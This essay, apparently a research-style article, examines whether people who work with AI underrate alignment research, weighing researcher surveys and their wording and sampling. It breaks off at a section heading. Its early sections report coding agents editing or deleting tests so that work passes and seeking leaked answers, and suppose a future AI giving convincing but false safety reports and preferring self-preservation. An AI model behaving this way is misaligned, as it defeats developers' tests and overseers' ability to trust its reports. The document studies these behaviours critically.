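# Do people who use AI every day underrate alignment research?

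## What does it mean to say that practitioners underrate alignment research?

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems aligned and finding out whether they are. Field (2025) observed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even AI experts are often sceptical of it. A narrower claim is that practitioners, meaning anyone whose work involves AI, give alignment research too little priority because the systems they work with every day are mostly useful. Most of the terms in this claim are loose and need to be defined before anyone can test it.

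### What alignment is

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, change them and run commands. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug that makes two tests fail. After failing to fix the bug, the agent edits the tests to accept the wrong result. Every test now passes, but the bug is still there. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure a system is trained or tested on without doing the intended task.

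Developers do run into coding assistants that cheat on tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) quote one developer in *ImpossibleBench* who complained that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file". To measure how often models cheat, they altered the tests in two standard collections of coding problems to contradict the written specification, then told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. A model that obeyed would fail the tests, so they counted every pass as cheating. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76 per cent of the tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent of those drawn from self-contained programming puzzles.

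The behaviour is much rarer on clear tasks than on impossible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 well-specified problems, and none of the agents hard-coded the expected answers in more than about 2 per cent of them. On nine further problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, each agent hard-coded answers two to four times. Newer models still show this tendency. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine of them hard repair jobs in a sealed environment that contained no answer. Nearly all of them went looking for one anyway, though they seldom did on easy problems.

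The long-run worry is similar. In some years, an AI company might have an AI system do most of the checking of whether its next model is safe to release. No employee could follow the work in detail, so employees would judge the system's report by whether it convinced them. If training had mainly rewarded convincing reports, the system might produce one whether or not the new model was safe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe a similar case, in which a system's confident answers survive human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. They expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens.

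The developer with the bug can open the test file and see what happened, but the company may learn of its problem only after release, when a powerful enough model could do irreversible damage. This possibility connects alignment with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued briefly for expecting such failures in a 2014 reply to Jaron Lanier. Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) had called the fear of AI a religious mythology laid over some useful techniques. Russell's concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

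He called a decision high-quality if it had high expected utility, meaning that its likely results score well on a function presumably specified by a human designer. He saw two difficulties. First, the function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

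The mathematical core is a point about optimisation, which Russell summarised as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose *n* variables describe the state of the world, the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, and the system looks for the feasible state that maximises the objective. The remaining *n* − *k* variables don't affect the objective, so the system will sacrifice any amount of them for the smallest gain in it, and will often push them to extreme values. An omitted variable is safe only if nothing in the objective competes with it. For example, suppose a controller's objective is a factory's output, which rises with every litre of water the factory draws from a river. If the objective omits the river's level, the plan that maximises output will drain the river.

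A longer list of variables is unlikely to be enough. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, there is very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly once systems leave the laboratory for the real world. An incomplete objective also does more harm in a more capable system, since a weak one would never find the plan that drains the river.

The coding agent fits Russell's argument fairly well. Passing tests stands in for writing a working program, and the objective omits whatever the tests don't cover. But developers train a language model with rewards rather than writing a utility function into it, and the details of that training can lead it to learn behavior they didn't intend. Gui, for instance, thinks that models learned to hunt for answers in training environments where the answers had leaked. Russell's argument gives a reason to expect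 some gap between request and result, but it doesn't establish how large the gap will be in systems that learn their goals this way.

### What alignment is not

An unreliable system fails at what it is trying to do. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. They call this a mistake, and reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover biases a system has absorbed in training. They expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, because there is no adversary. Testing works less well on a system that games tests.

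Misalignment and ordinary error can look alike from the outside. In the experiments by Gabor and colleagues, Google's agent deleted the test file in a handful of runs, which is what the angry developer had complained of. But it did so after passing the tests with a correct solution, and the researchers attributed the deletions to training in tidying up temporary files. Another agent often submitted partial solutions that handled many of the test cases without solving the general problem. The researchers counted these as misaligned but granted that they could be seen as an honest best effort.

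Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person sets out to do harm and the system helps. Better alignment does not necessarily reduce it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a generally intelligent system that did what people wanted would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk. They think approaches without this side effect are possible in principle. Lanier went further and doubted that the distinction between misuse and misalignment matters much. If small killer drones are flying about, he argued, it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them, because society has to control the drones either way. His argument is persuasive for drones but less so for a coding agent, whose access to files makes it both useful and able to do damage.

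"AI safety research" is broader than all of this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of researchers, defined it as research aimed primarily at minimising the potential risks of AI systems and not at improving their capabilities. The examples given included policy research on the public benefits of AI and, in one version of the question, methods for reducing bias. A respondent who wants more AI safety research may be thinking of biased hiring software and have no view about alignment.

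### Who counts as a practitioner

The word "practitioner" covers groups of people with little in common. Researchers publish papers at AI conferences, and some of them rarely use a commercial model. Engineers build products with models they didn't train. Staff at the leading AI companies train the models. Many lawyers, analysts and teachers only use the finished tools.

These people see different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that automated checks flagged attempts to get answers from outside the task's own materials in roughly a fifth of training episodes in one set of environments. Cheating that earned a reward was much rarer, at about 0.06 per cent of episodes in a large family of coding environments. Someone on the training team works with such figures, but a lawyer who uses the finished model to summarise contracts would have to read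 a long technical document to learn that they exist.

Field asked 111 people with a background in machine learning to rate their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. On whether people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Yet industry staff also most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time, averaging 1.86 against 2.14 for safety researchers. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, so the small difference on the second statement may be noise, though the gap on catastrophic risk is much wider.

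Evidence about one group therefore does not apply to another, and the available samples leave some groups out. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Field's survey required graduate coursework or professional experience in machine learning, and it grouped everyone in industry together, whether they trained models at a leading AI company or applied them at a bank. Neither survey can show what people who only use AI tools believe. People who publish in the field are also not necessarily daily users, meaning people who use AI tools on most days.

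### What counts as priority

Stated priority is how much attention people say a problem should get when asked directly. Grace and colleagues measured it by asking whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. "More" is an easy answer because the question doesn't require respondents to give anything else lower priority.

Comparative priority is how people rank the problem against other things they could work on. The same researchers summarised Russell's argument for some respondents and asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI. Most respondents called the problem important, but they did not generally rate work on it as more valuable than work on other AI problems.

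A problem is salient to someone if they think of it without being prompted. To measure this, an interviewer has to ask an open question before mentioning the problem. If a questionnaire has already brought up human extinction, the interviewer can't tell whether the respondent would have thought of it unprompted.

Finally, people can underrate alignment research in their conduct, by giving it too little time, money or care. Researchers choose topics, managers set budgets, and engineers can take precautions like those Zhong and colleagues recommend, such as hiding the tests from a coding agent or letting it stop and call for a human. On one set of impossible tasks, the option to stop cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Such precautions are not alignment research, but they show whether someone takes the underlying problem seriously.

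A hypothetical engineer at an insurance company builds claims software with coding agents all day. When a survey asks whether society should give alignment research more priority, she ticks "much more". When asked to rank it against other problems she might work on, she puts it below running costs, data protection, invented facts and slow responses. Weeks earlier, when a colleague asked what worried her about AI, she talked about fake videos and her brother's job. At work she accepts the agent's changes whenever the tests pass, without checking whether it changed the tests. Her stated priority is as high as the survey allows, but she scores low on ranking, unprompted concern and behavior at work.

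A practitioner who supports alignment research in a survey but doesn't work on it may be sincere and consistent, because she was asked what society should do and can think that specialists should do it. But a writer who had only her survey answer would call her a supporter of alignment research, while one who had only watched her work would say that she ignores the problem.

### Underrated by what standard?

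To underrate something is to rate it lower than some standard requires. One possible standard is the person's own stated beliefs. Suppose a researcher says that advanced AI has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction, that more research would noticeably lower that chance, and that hardly anyone is doing it. If she then says that such research is no more valuable than the average problem in AI, her answers are hard to reconcile. Surveys that cover all of these beliefs can detect this. A high estimate of the risk isn't enough to show that she underrates the research, because she might also think that present methods are hopeless or that the problem will be solved without her.

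Russell offered some support for that last thought on Edge, where he gave reasons for optimism alongside his warning. He wrote that there are solid economic incentives to solve the problem as machines move into human surroundings, and that learning what people value does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Someone who accepts both the warning and the optimism can give alignment a low priority without contradicting herself.

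The other standard is what the evidence supports. A whole profession could hold consistent beliefs about AI and be wrong about the danger. To show that practitioners underrate alignment research in this sense, one has to argue about the value of the research, which depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, how much an extra year of work would reduce it, and what the same people would otherwise be doing. Opinion surveys cannot supply that argument, and practitioners could turn out to give alignment too much priority.

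A person can underrate alignment research by one standard and not by the other. The insurance engineer may care exactly as much as her beliefs warrant and still care too little, because those beliefs are mistaken. The researcher with the one in ten estimate may spend far less time on alignment than her beliefs demand, yet about as much as it deserves if her estimate is far too high.

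## How much priority do AI researchers give alignment when asked directly?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest record of researchers' stated priorities. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round.

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team listed everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and found email addresses for 92 per cent of them, about 20,000 people. In a pilot, they offered payment to one group of about a thousand and nothing to another. After comparing response rates, they decided to offer everyone $50. To ask more questions without taking more of each person's time, they showed most respondents only a random part of the questionnaire, so only about half of respondents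 answered the question on safety research.

### Seven in ten want more safety research

The question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. In 2023, 34 per cent of respondents chose "much more" and 36 per cent "more". Another 22 per cent wanted about the same, 6 per cent less and 2 per cent much less.

AI Impacts released the 2024 results only in September 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander cited them a month later while arguing that AI companies did not invent the worry about extinction to promote their products. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the number of respondents and the main results but no response rate. The earlier figures in the table come from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts.

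| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 on this question | somewhat above the 2023 rate | 49% |
| 2022 | 738, of whom 263 on this question | 17% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,329 on this question | 15% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 in all | – | 72% |

Nearly all of the change came between 2016 and 2022. So few people answered in those years that the sampling error is about 8 points either way for 2016 and 6 for 2022, but a 19-point rise is too large to be due to chance. The two-point changes since then could easily be noise.

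The 2022 round closed in early August, before ChatGPT launched, and the next ran in October 2023, when far more capable models were in wide use. The share didn't dip between them, as it should have if a year of using helpful models had made researchers care less about safety research. This is weak evidence, though, because the published results don't separate researchers who used the new models from those who didn't. Two widely signed open letters on AI safety also appeared in 2023, and governments began to discuss regulation, which may have pushed opinion the other way. The 2023 round drew on six venues instead of two, but this probably matters little, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues answered much like everyone else.

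In this question, "more" also means more than at present, and the present amount can change between surveys. If safety research grew between 2016 and 2023, someone with a fixed idea of the right amount would have moved from "more" towards "about the same". A steady share answering "more" after 2022 could therefore mean that respondents want a larger amount of research than before, or that they have little idea how much exists.

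### What counted as safety research

The 70 per cent figure is for AI safety research, which the survey defined much more broadly than alignment research. The examples that Grace and colleagues gave all respondents were policy research, making machine learning easier for humans to interpret, studying long-term existential risks and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification). Interpretability and some of the work on existential risk count as alignment research, formal verification may, and policy research does not.

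Only half of the 2023 respondents saw the example about bias. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, well within chance, so there is no sign that the example drew in people who care about fairness and little else on the list. But both versions of the question mentioned policy and neither was limited to alignment, so the comparison can't show how many respondents had alignment in mind.

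Their answers to another question suggest that many were thinking of something other than alignment. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion was next at 79 per cent, followed by dangerous groups making powerful tools and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, both at 73 per cent. In the published ranking, a powerful system causing a catastrophe because its goals were badly set came seventh, and systems with the wrong goals gradually reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth. Most of the higher-ranked scenarios concern what people do with AI, and a system that reliably did what an authoritarian ruler intended would help him.

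Respondents could also say they wanted more safety research without giving anything up. A question about the pace of AI progress came closer to a trade-off. Asked what rate over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35 per cent of 675 respondents chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster. Combined with the 70 per cent who wanted more safety research, these figures imply that at least half of that group did not want AI to slow down. The two views are consistent, since one can want both safety research and other AI research to grow. But the figures suggest that fewer researchers would favour more safety research if they had to give something up for it.

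In 2023, 55 per cent of the 671 researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59 per cent in 2022. Researchers who hold this view could still support safety research. They may believe that the public worries about the wrong risks, or that the right amount of research is modest but still above the present level.

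### The answers on Russell's argument

ESPAI comes closest to alignment itself in three questions about Russell's argument. Respondents read a passage from his 2014 text, including the point about unconstrained variables and the comparison with King Midas. AI Impacts then asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today and how hard it is. The full answers for 2023 were:

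| Important problem? (1,322 answers) | Value of working on it today, compared with other problems in AI (1,321 answers) | Difficulty, compared with other problems in AI (1,274 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem: 5% | Much less valuable: 8% | Much easier: 3% |
| Not important: 9% | Less valuable: 22% | Easier: 10% |
| Moderately important: 32% | As valuable: 39% | As hard: 30% |
| Very important: 41% | More valuable: 22% | Harder: 36% |
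| Among the most important in the field: 13% | Much more valuable: 9% | Much harder: 21% |

Only 14 per cent of respondents dismissed Russell's problem. More than half called it at least very important, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet on average they considered work on it about as valuable as work on other AI problems, with 31 per cent rating it above that midpoint and 30 per cent below.

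The pattern was much the same in 2022, but according to Grace and colleagues, researchers in both later rounds rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than researchers had in 2016. Ratings of how valuable it is to work on the problem rose to average over those years.

ESPAI lets us estimate a rough minimum for how many researchers resemble the one in the previous section, who sees a one in ten chance of disaster but rates work on preventing it no higher than other work. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Only 31 per cent rated work on Russell's problem above other work in AI. Even if everyone in that 31 per cent also gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, about a fifth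 of respondents would still see that much risk and rate the work no higher than other AI work. The two figures come from overlapping random samples of the survey's respondents, so the estimate is accurate to within a few points. The true share is probably higher, because some of the people who rated the work highly will have given low probabilities.

Of the researchers in ESPAI, these are the most likely to be underrating alignment given their own beliefs, but they may have good reasons for their answers.

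### Why important and hard need not mean urgent

The value of an extra year of work on a problem is roughly the harm the problem would do if nobody solved it, multiplied by how much the year raises the chance of solving it. Judging a problem's importance means judging only the harm. Suppose problem A would do 100 units of harm and problem B would do 10, but a year's work raises the chance of solving A by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of solving B by 1 point. A year's work on either problem is then worth 0.1 units, even though A is ten times as important.

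Difficulty also affects alignment's priority, usually by lowering it. The harder a problem is, the less a year of work is likely to achieve, so someone who ticks "much harder" has given a reason to work on something else. But difficulty can also be a reason to start early, if a solution needs many steps that researchers must take in sequence. Which effect is larger depends on how much time researchers have.

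In 2023 most respondents thought there was plenty of time. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A researcher who believed this could reasonably expect a year of alignment work to achieve more in the 2030s, on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, than on the models of 2023. The question asked about the value of working on the problem "today", and she would answer that it is better to wait. Her plan fails if the systems arrive early, so the forecast supports leaving most of the work until later, but hardly all of it. Because the argument for waiting depends so heavily on the date, answers from October 2023 are a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

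Some respondents may also have accepted only part of Russell's argument, which claims both that a system will exploit gaps in its objective and that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of those asked, 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait for which the median answer fell below an even chance. A researcher who holds both views would expect many agents to edit their own tests and few to resist being switched off. She could call the problem very important, because unreliable agents are costly, and still see no reason to put it ahead of other costly problems.

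The comparison with "other problems in AI" is also demanding, because people tend to choose research topics they think worthwhile, and few of these respondents had chosen this one. Only about a tenth said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. An even split may be a good result for a topic most of them don't work on.

Read strictly, though, "as valuable" means that moving a researcher from another AI problem to this one would gain nothing, and that the field therefore divides its effort about right. This seems to conflict with the 70 per cent who want society to give safety research more priority. Both answers can hold if respondents want new money and new people for safety without taking any from their own field, or if the safety research they want more of is mostly not alignment. Either way, ESPAI is weaker evidence of support for alignment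 research than the 70 per cent suggests.

### Objections to the extinction questions

Critics have attacked ESPAI mainly for its questions about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how these questions are framed. It also discusses the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. Critics of the movement say this preoccupation draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, write more generally that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI, which tends to dwell on extreme promises and threats. They work in science and technology studies at University College London, and surveyed more than 4,000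 AI researchers to find out whether that debate represents researchers' opinions.

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, answers critics of the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. She also grants that the numbers are rough, in response to the criticism that even AI experts have no sound technical basis for predicting the future of AI. She argues that they are still worth collecting because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI took existential risk seriously, and even uncertain guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to refute this.

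For that purpose her reply is convincing, because the guesses need only be sincere, but it is less convincing as a defence of the size of the numbers. Grace also reports that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. This shows, as she argues, that activists did not produce the result. But someone who has hardly considered the question and answers "5 per cent" may only mean "unlikely, though I can't rule it out". The answer is little evidence of whether they would have raised the subject themselves, or of how much work they think the risk deserves.

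Respondents don't have to estimate probabilities to answer the question on safety research, so this criticism applies less to it. Their answers could still be biased if the extinction questions made them anxious before they reached it.

### Who answered and who did not

When 85 per cent of people ignore a survey, those who answer may be the ones with strong feelings about its subject. Grace offers several reasons to think this did not happen on a large scale. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could have seen at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end. Grace and colleagues report that the equivalent figure for 2022 was only 73 per cent, which makes that year's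 68 per cent result somewhat less reliable.

Some groups did respond less than others. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person invited, women about 66 per cent, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia 84 per cent. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would make the sample look less worried than the field. Seniority made little difference to the risk estimates. AI Impacts found that 58 per cent of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 56 per cent of those with more than 10,000 citations.

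Most of this defence concerns extinction, but similar arithmetic applies to the 70 per cent. Grace takes the tenth of respondents particularly interested in smarter-than-human machines as a rough upper limit on how many belong to the AI safety community. If all of them wanted more safety research, about 67 per cent of the other respondents did too. She also mentions an informal poll, which she describes as tiny, suggesting that about a tenth of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks this unlikely. If all of those people opposed more safety research, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, about 64 per cent of everyone invited would be in favour.

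Support would be a minority view among all the researchers invited only if fewer than about 46 per cent of the non-respondents shared it, compared with 70 per cent of those who answered. A gap that wide is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one. Self-selection could plausibly have inflated the headline figure by several points, but it is unlikely to have turned a minority into a majority.

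The response rate is not unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 per cent and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 per cent. She adds that O'Donovan and colleagues got 4 per cent and apparently excluded a fifth of their completed questionnaires. This is a fair point about whose sample better represents the field, although Grace is comparing another team's survey with her own. It doesn't answer the complaint in Scientific American about framing, because researchers can put a badly chosen question to a representative sample.

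Another reason for suspicion is that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research by Grace and colleagues. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Her reply answers the charge of tailoring results, but it doesn't address the possibility that a research group chooses its questions out of its own convictions, without pressure from a funder.

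### How far wording moves the answers

The most serious technical objection is that answers depend on how the question is worded, and much of the evidence for this comes from ESPAI itself. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. On the question about tasks, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years reached a 50% chance at 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached it at 34.

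The extinction questions produced a similarly odd result. When AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16 per cent. When it asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, the median was 10 per cent and the mean was 19 per cent. The second probability should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so they did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

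Results also vary between surveys. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the two conferences that ESPAI then used. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability these researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, on a scale with the same labels as ESPAI's. ESPAI's median was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Grace accepts that wording matters. Her team discovered this by asking different groups the same question in different ways, and it still does this and publishes the differences. It also tests new questions by having people think aloud as they answer. This is a reasonable defence of the extinction estimates, since every version of the question in 2023 gave a median of 5 or 10 per cent, which is consistent with the claim that researchers see a real but minority chance of disaster.

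The safety question has been tested much less thoroughly. The only variation in 2023 was the extra example about bias. The definition was still broad, and respondents still didn't have to give anything up to prioritize safety. A harder version would ask them to divide a fixed budget between alignment research, other safety work and making systems more capable. The answers on Russell's problem, which respondents did have to compare with other problems, suggest that alignment would get a respectable but not large share.

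## What do AI researchers worry about when the question is open?

ESPAI asked researchers about risks that the questionnaire described. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and gave them an empty text box for the answer. About 3 per cent of those who answered wrote about existential risk, a figure that appears in the paper's summary. It is a fair count of the people who named extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but it understates how many were thinking about alignment.

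### Who answered

The team started from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related sections of arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before journals publish them. Those papers had 165,226 authors. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 of these authors, picked at random. It sent two reminders and offered no payment.

The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, of whom 5,318 finished. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the people invited, and 3,718 people, or 3.7 per cent of those invited, answered the open question. With so few replies, the percentages describe the respondents much better than they describe the field. The bias could run in either direction, since researchers who are frightened of AI and those who are tired of hearing about extinction might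 both be keen to respond.

Three quarters of the respondents said that their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. Some develop AI methods, while others are scientists and engineers who apply AI tools in other fields. The second group is closer to the daily users in the claim about usefulness, but the published results include no comparison of the two groups.

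### What they wrote

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. They ended up with 51 categories, or codes, and gave each answer up to three of them. The main coder was Ananya Karanam. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a summer of reading thousands of answers and grants that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The most common worries, along with those closest to alignment, were:

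| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

No worry came close to dominating. Alignment and control tied for ninth place with privacy, regulation and poor performance, and existential risk came sixteenth.

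The exact order depends on how the coders defined the categories. They defined malicious use as intentional harm and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use. But their published example of misuse is a respondent who feared what AI could do "in the wrong hands", which sounds intentional. Karanam notes that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so coders often had little detail to work from. The paper doesn't report how often two coders would have put an answer in the same category.

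A code also can't show everything a respondent had in mind. The published example for the malicious use code comes from someone who feared bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry companies, but added that they were not worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI". The table doesn't distinguish this person, who had considered the scenario and rejected it, from someone who never thought of it.

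### How many answers were about alignment

The 3 per cent figure covers only the code for existential risk, which the team defined as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. A typical answer was "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Someone who worried about handing important decisions to AI without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests went under "alignment and control" instead. The code for advanced AI covered the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, and the one for disempowerment covered the loss of human agency or meaning through automation. Adding up the four codes gives

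4.0 + 3.4 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 10.4 per cent.

This sum is the most the four codes could cover, because it counts an answer once for each code it has. For example, an answer about a misaligned superintelligence killing everyone could fall under "alignment and control", "existential risk" and "advanced AI". If the codes overlapped as much as possible, only 4.0 per cent of answers would have any of them.

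The real overlap is probably much smaller than that. The shares of all the codes add up to about 137 per cent, so the average answer had fewer than 1.4 codes. O'Donovan and colleagues also report that nearly 25 per cent of answers had at least one of the four codes about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use). The shares of those four codes add up to 26.8 per cent. If the alignment codes overlapped to the same degree, they would cover between 9 and 10 per cent of answers. They may overlap more, because the fears they describe are closely related.

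Not all of these answers are about alignment. The published example for advanced AI is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which is hardly a worry. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that matches or beats humans at most tasks. But some answers outside the four codes do seem to concern alignment. One respondent whose answer was coded "safety" (1.6 per cent) feared that AGI would arrive before anyone was ready for it. Another 3.8 per cent worried that AI systems are black boxes, and working out what happens inside them is a large part of alignment research. It therefore seems reasonable to think that between one in twenty and one in ten respondents named something close to alignment.

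This could be as much as three times the headline figure. Karanam writes that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. At 10.4 per cent, alignment would almost match malicious use at the top of the table, but the comparison would be unfair because combining codes makes other topics larger too. Worries about how people use AI would still be more than twice as common.

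### Why a single worry can't measure importance

Asking AI researchers what worries them most measures only how many put each topic first. It doesn't measure where the others would rank alignment, so a low count can't show that they think it unimportant. If every researcher thought alignment was the second most serious problem in the field, and they all disagreed about the first, its count would be zero.

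The open question measures salience, or which worries come to mind unprompted. The same respondents also saw a list of possible harms and could tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 77 per cent ticked misinformation and 65 per cent ticked the use of personal data without consent. When they answered in their own words, only 8.8 per cent mentioned misinformation and 4.0 per cent mentioned privacy. Someone who read only the written answers might wrongly conclude that nine in ten researchers are unconcerned about misinformation.

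Part of that gap comes from the list's format and wording, not from reminding people. Ticking a box is easy, respondents could tick several, and the question was only whether AI could have a negative effect, which people can believe without being worried about it. A fairer test would ask one random group to write down their main worry and another to pick one from a list.

Alignment probably has a similar gap. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers want AI to reflect human values, which is close to what many people mean by alignment. Few of them named alignment as their main worry. The written answers don't conflict with ESPAI, where more than half of respondents called Russell's problem at least very important after reading a description of it, because most people can think a problem is important even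 if few think of it first.

Worrying about something is also different from wanting more work on it. A researcher might think alignment is a serious problem that a well-funded effort would solve, and favour the funding, but worry more about propaganda because she can't see what anyone could do about it. The paper's summary therefore goes further than the question allows when it says that only 3 per cent of researchers "prioritise existential risks".

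The paper concludes that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that are already of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". There is a reasonable argument for working on the risks that already concern the public, since researchers and the British public largely agreed about which harms to expect. But the written answers don't justify neglecting potential future risks. A risk's danger doesn't depend on how many people name it first, and probably few of the respondents who named something else were comparing the two risks.

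Low salience can still matter in practice, because people like the insurance engineer seldom take precautions against a problem that doesn't occur to them.

### Belief in human-level AI

Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to name these fears than those who didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest did neither. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. These figures are so low that they probably describe existential risk and alignment separately, not combined. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype, at 10 per cent compared with 2 per cent of those who agreed.

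Someone who thinks machines will never match human abilities has little reason to fear losing control to them, and more reason to fear that people will trust overrated products. This suggests that low concern about alignment may have nothing to do with how useful the tools are. A researcher may use a model every day, find it helpful and still ignore long-run alignment because she doubts that anything much more capable is coming.

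The people who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and, according to Tech Brew, to see more benefits than risks. As a group, they were both keener on AI and more likely to name its most extreme dangers. These are averages, so the same individuals didn't necessarily hold both views. But if enthusiasm for AI generally removed the fear of losing control of it, the keener group would probably name that fear less often.

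The results don't show that belief in AGI causes the worry. The team didn't define AGI, so respondents may have pictured quite different machines, and "inevitable" could mean in five years or in two hundred. Even among those who agreed that AGI is inevitable, the great majority named a different worry.

### Firms and universities

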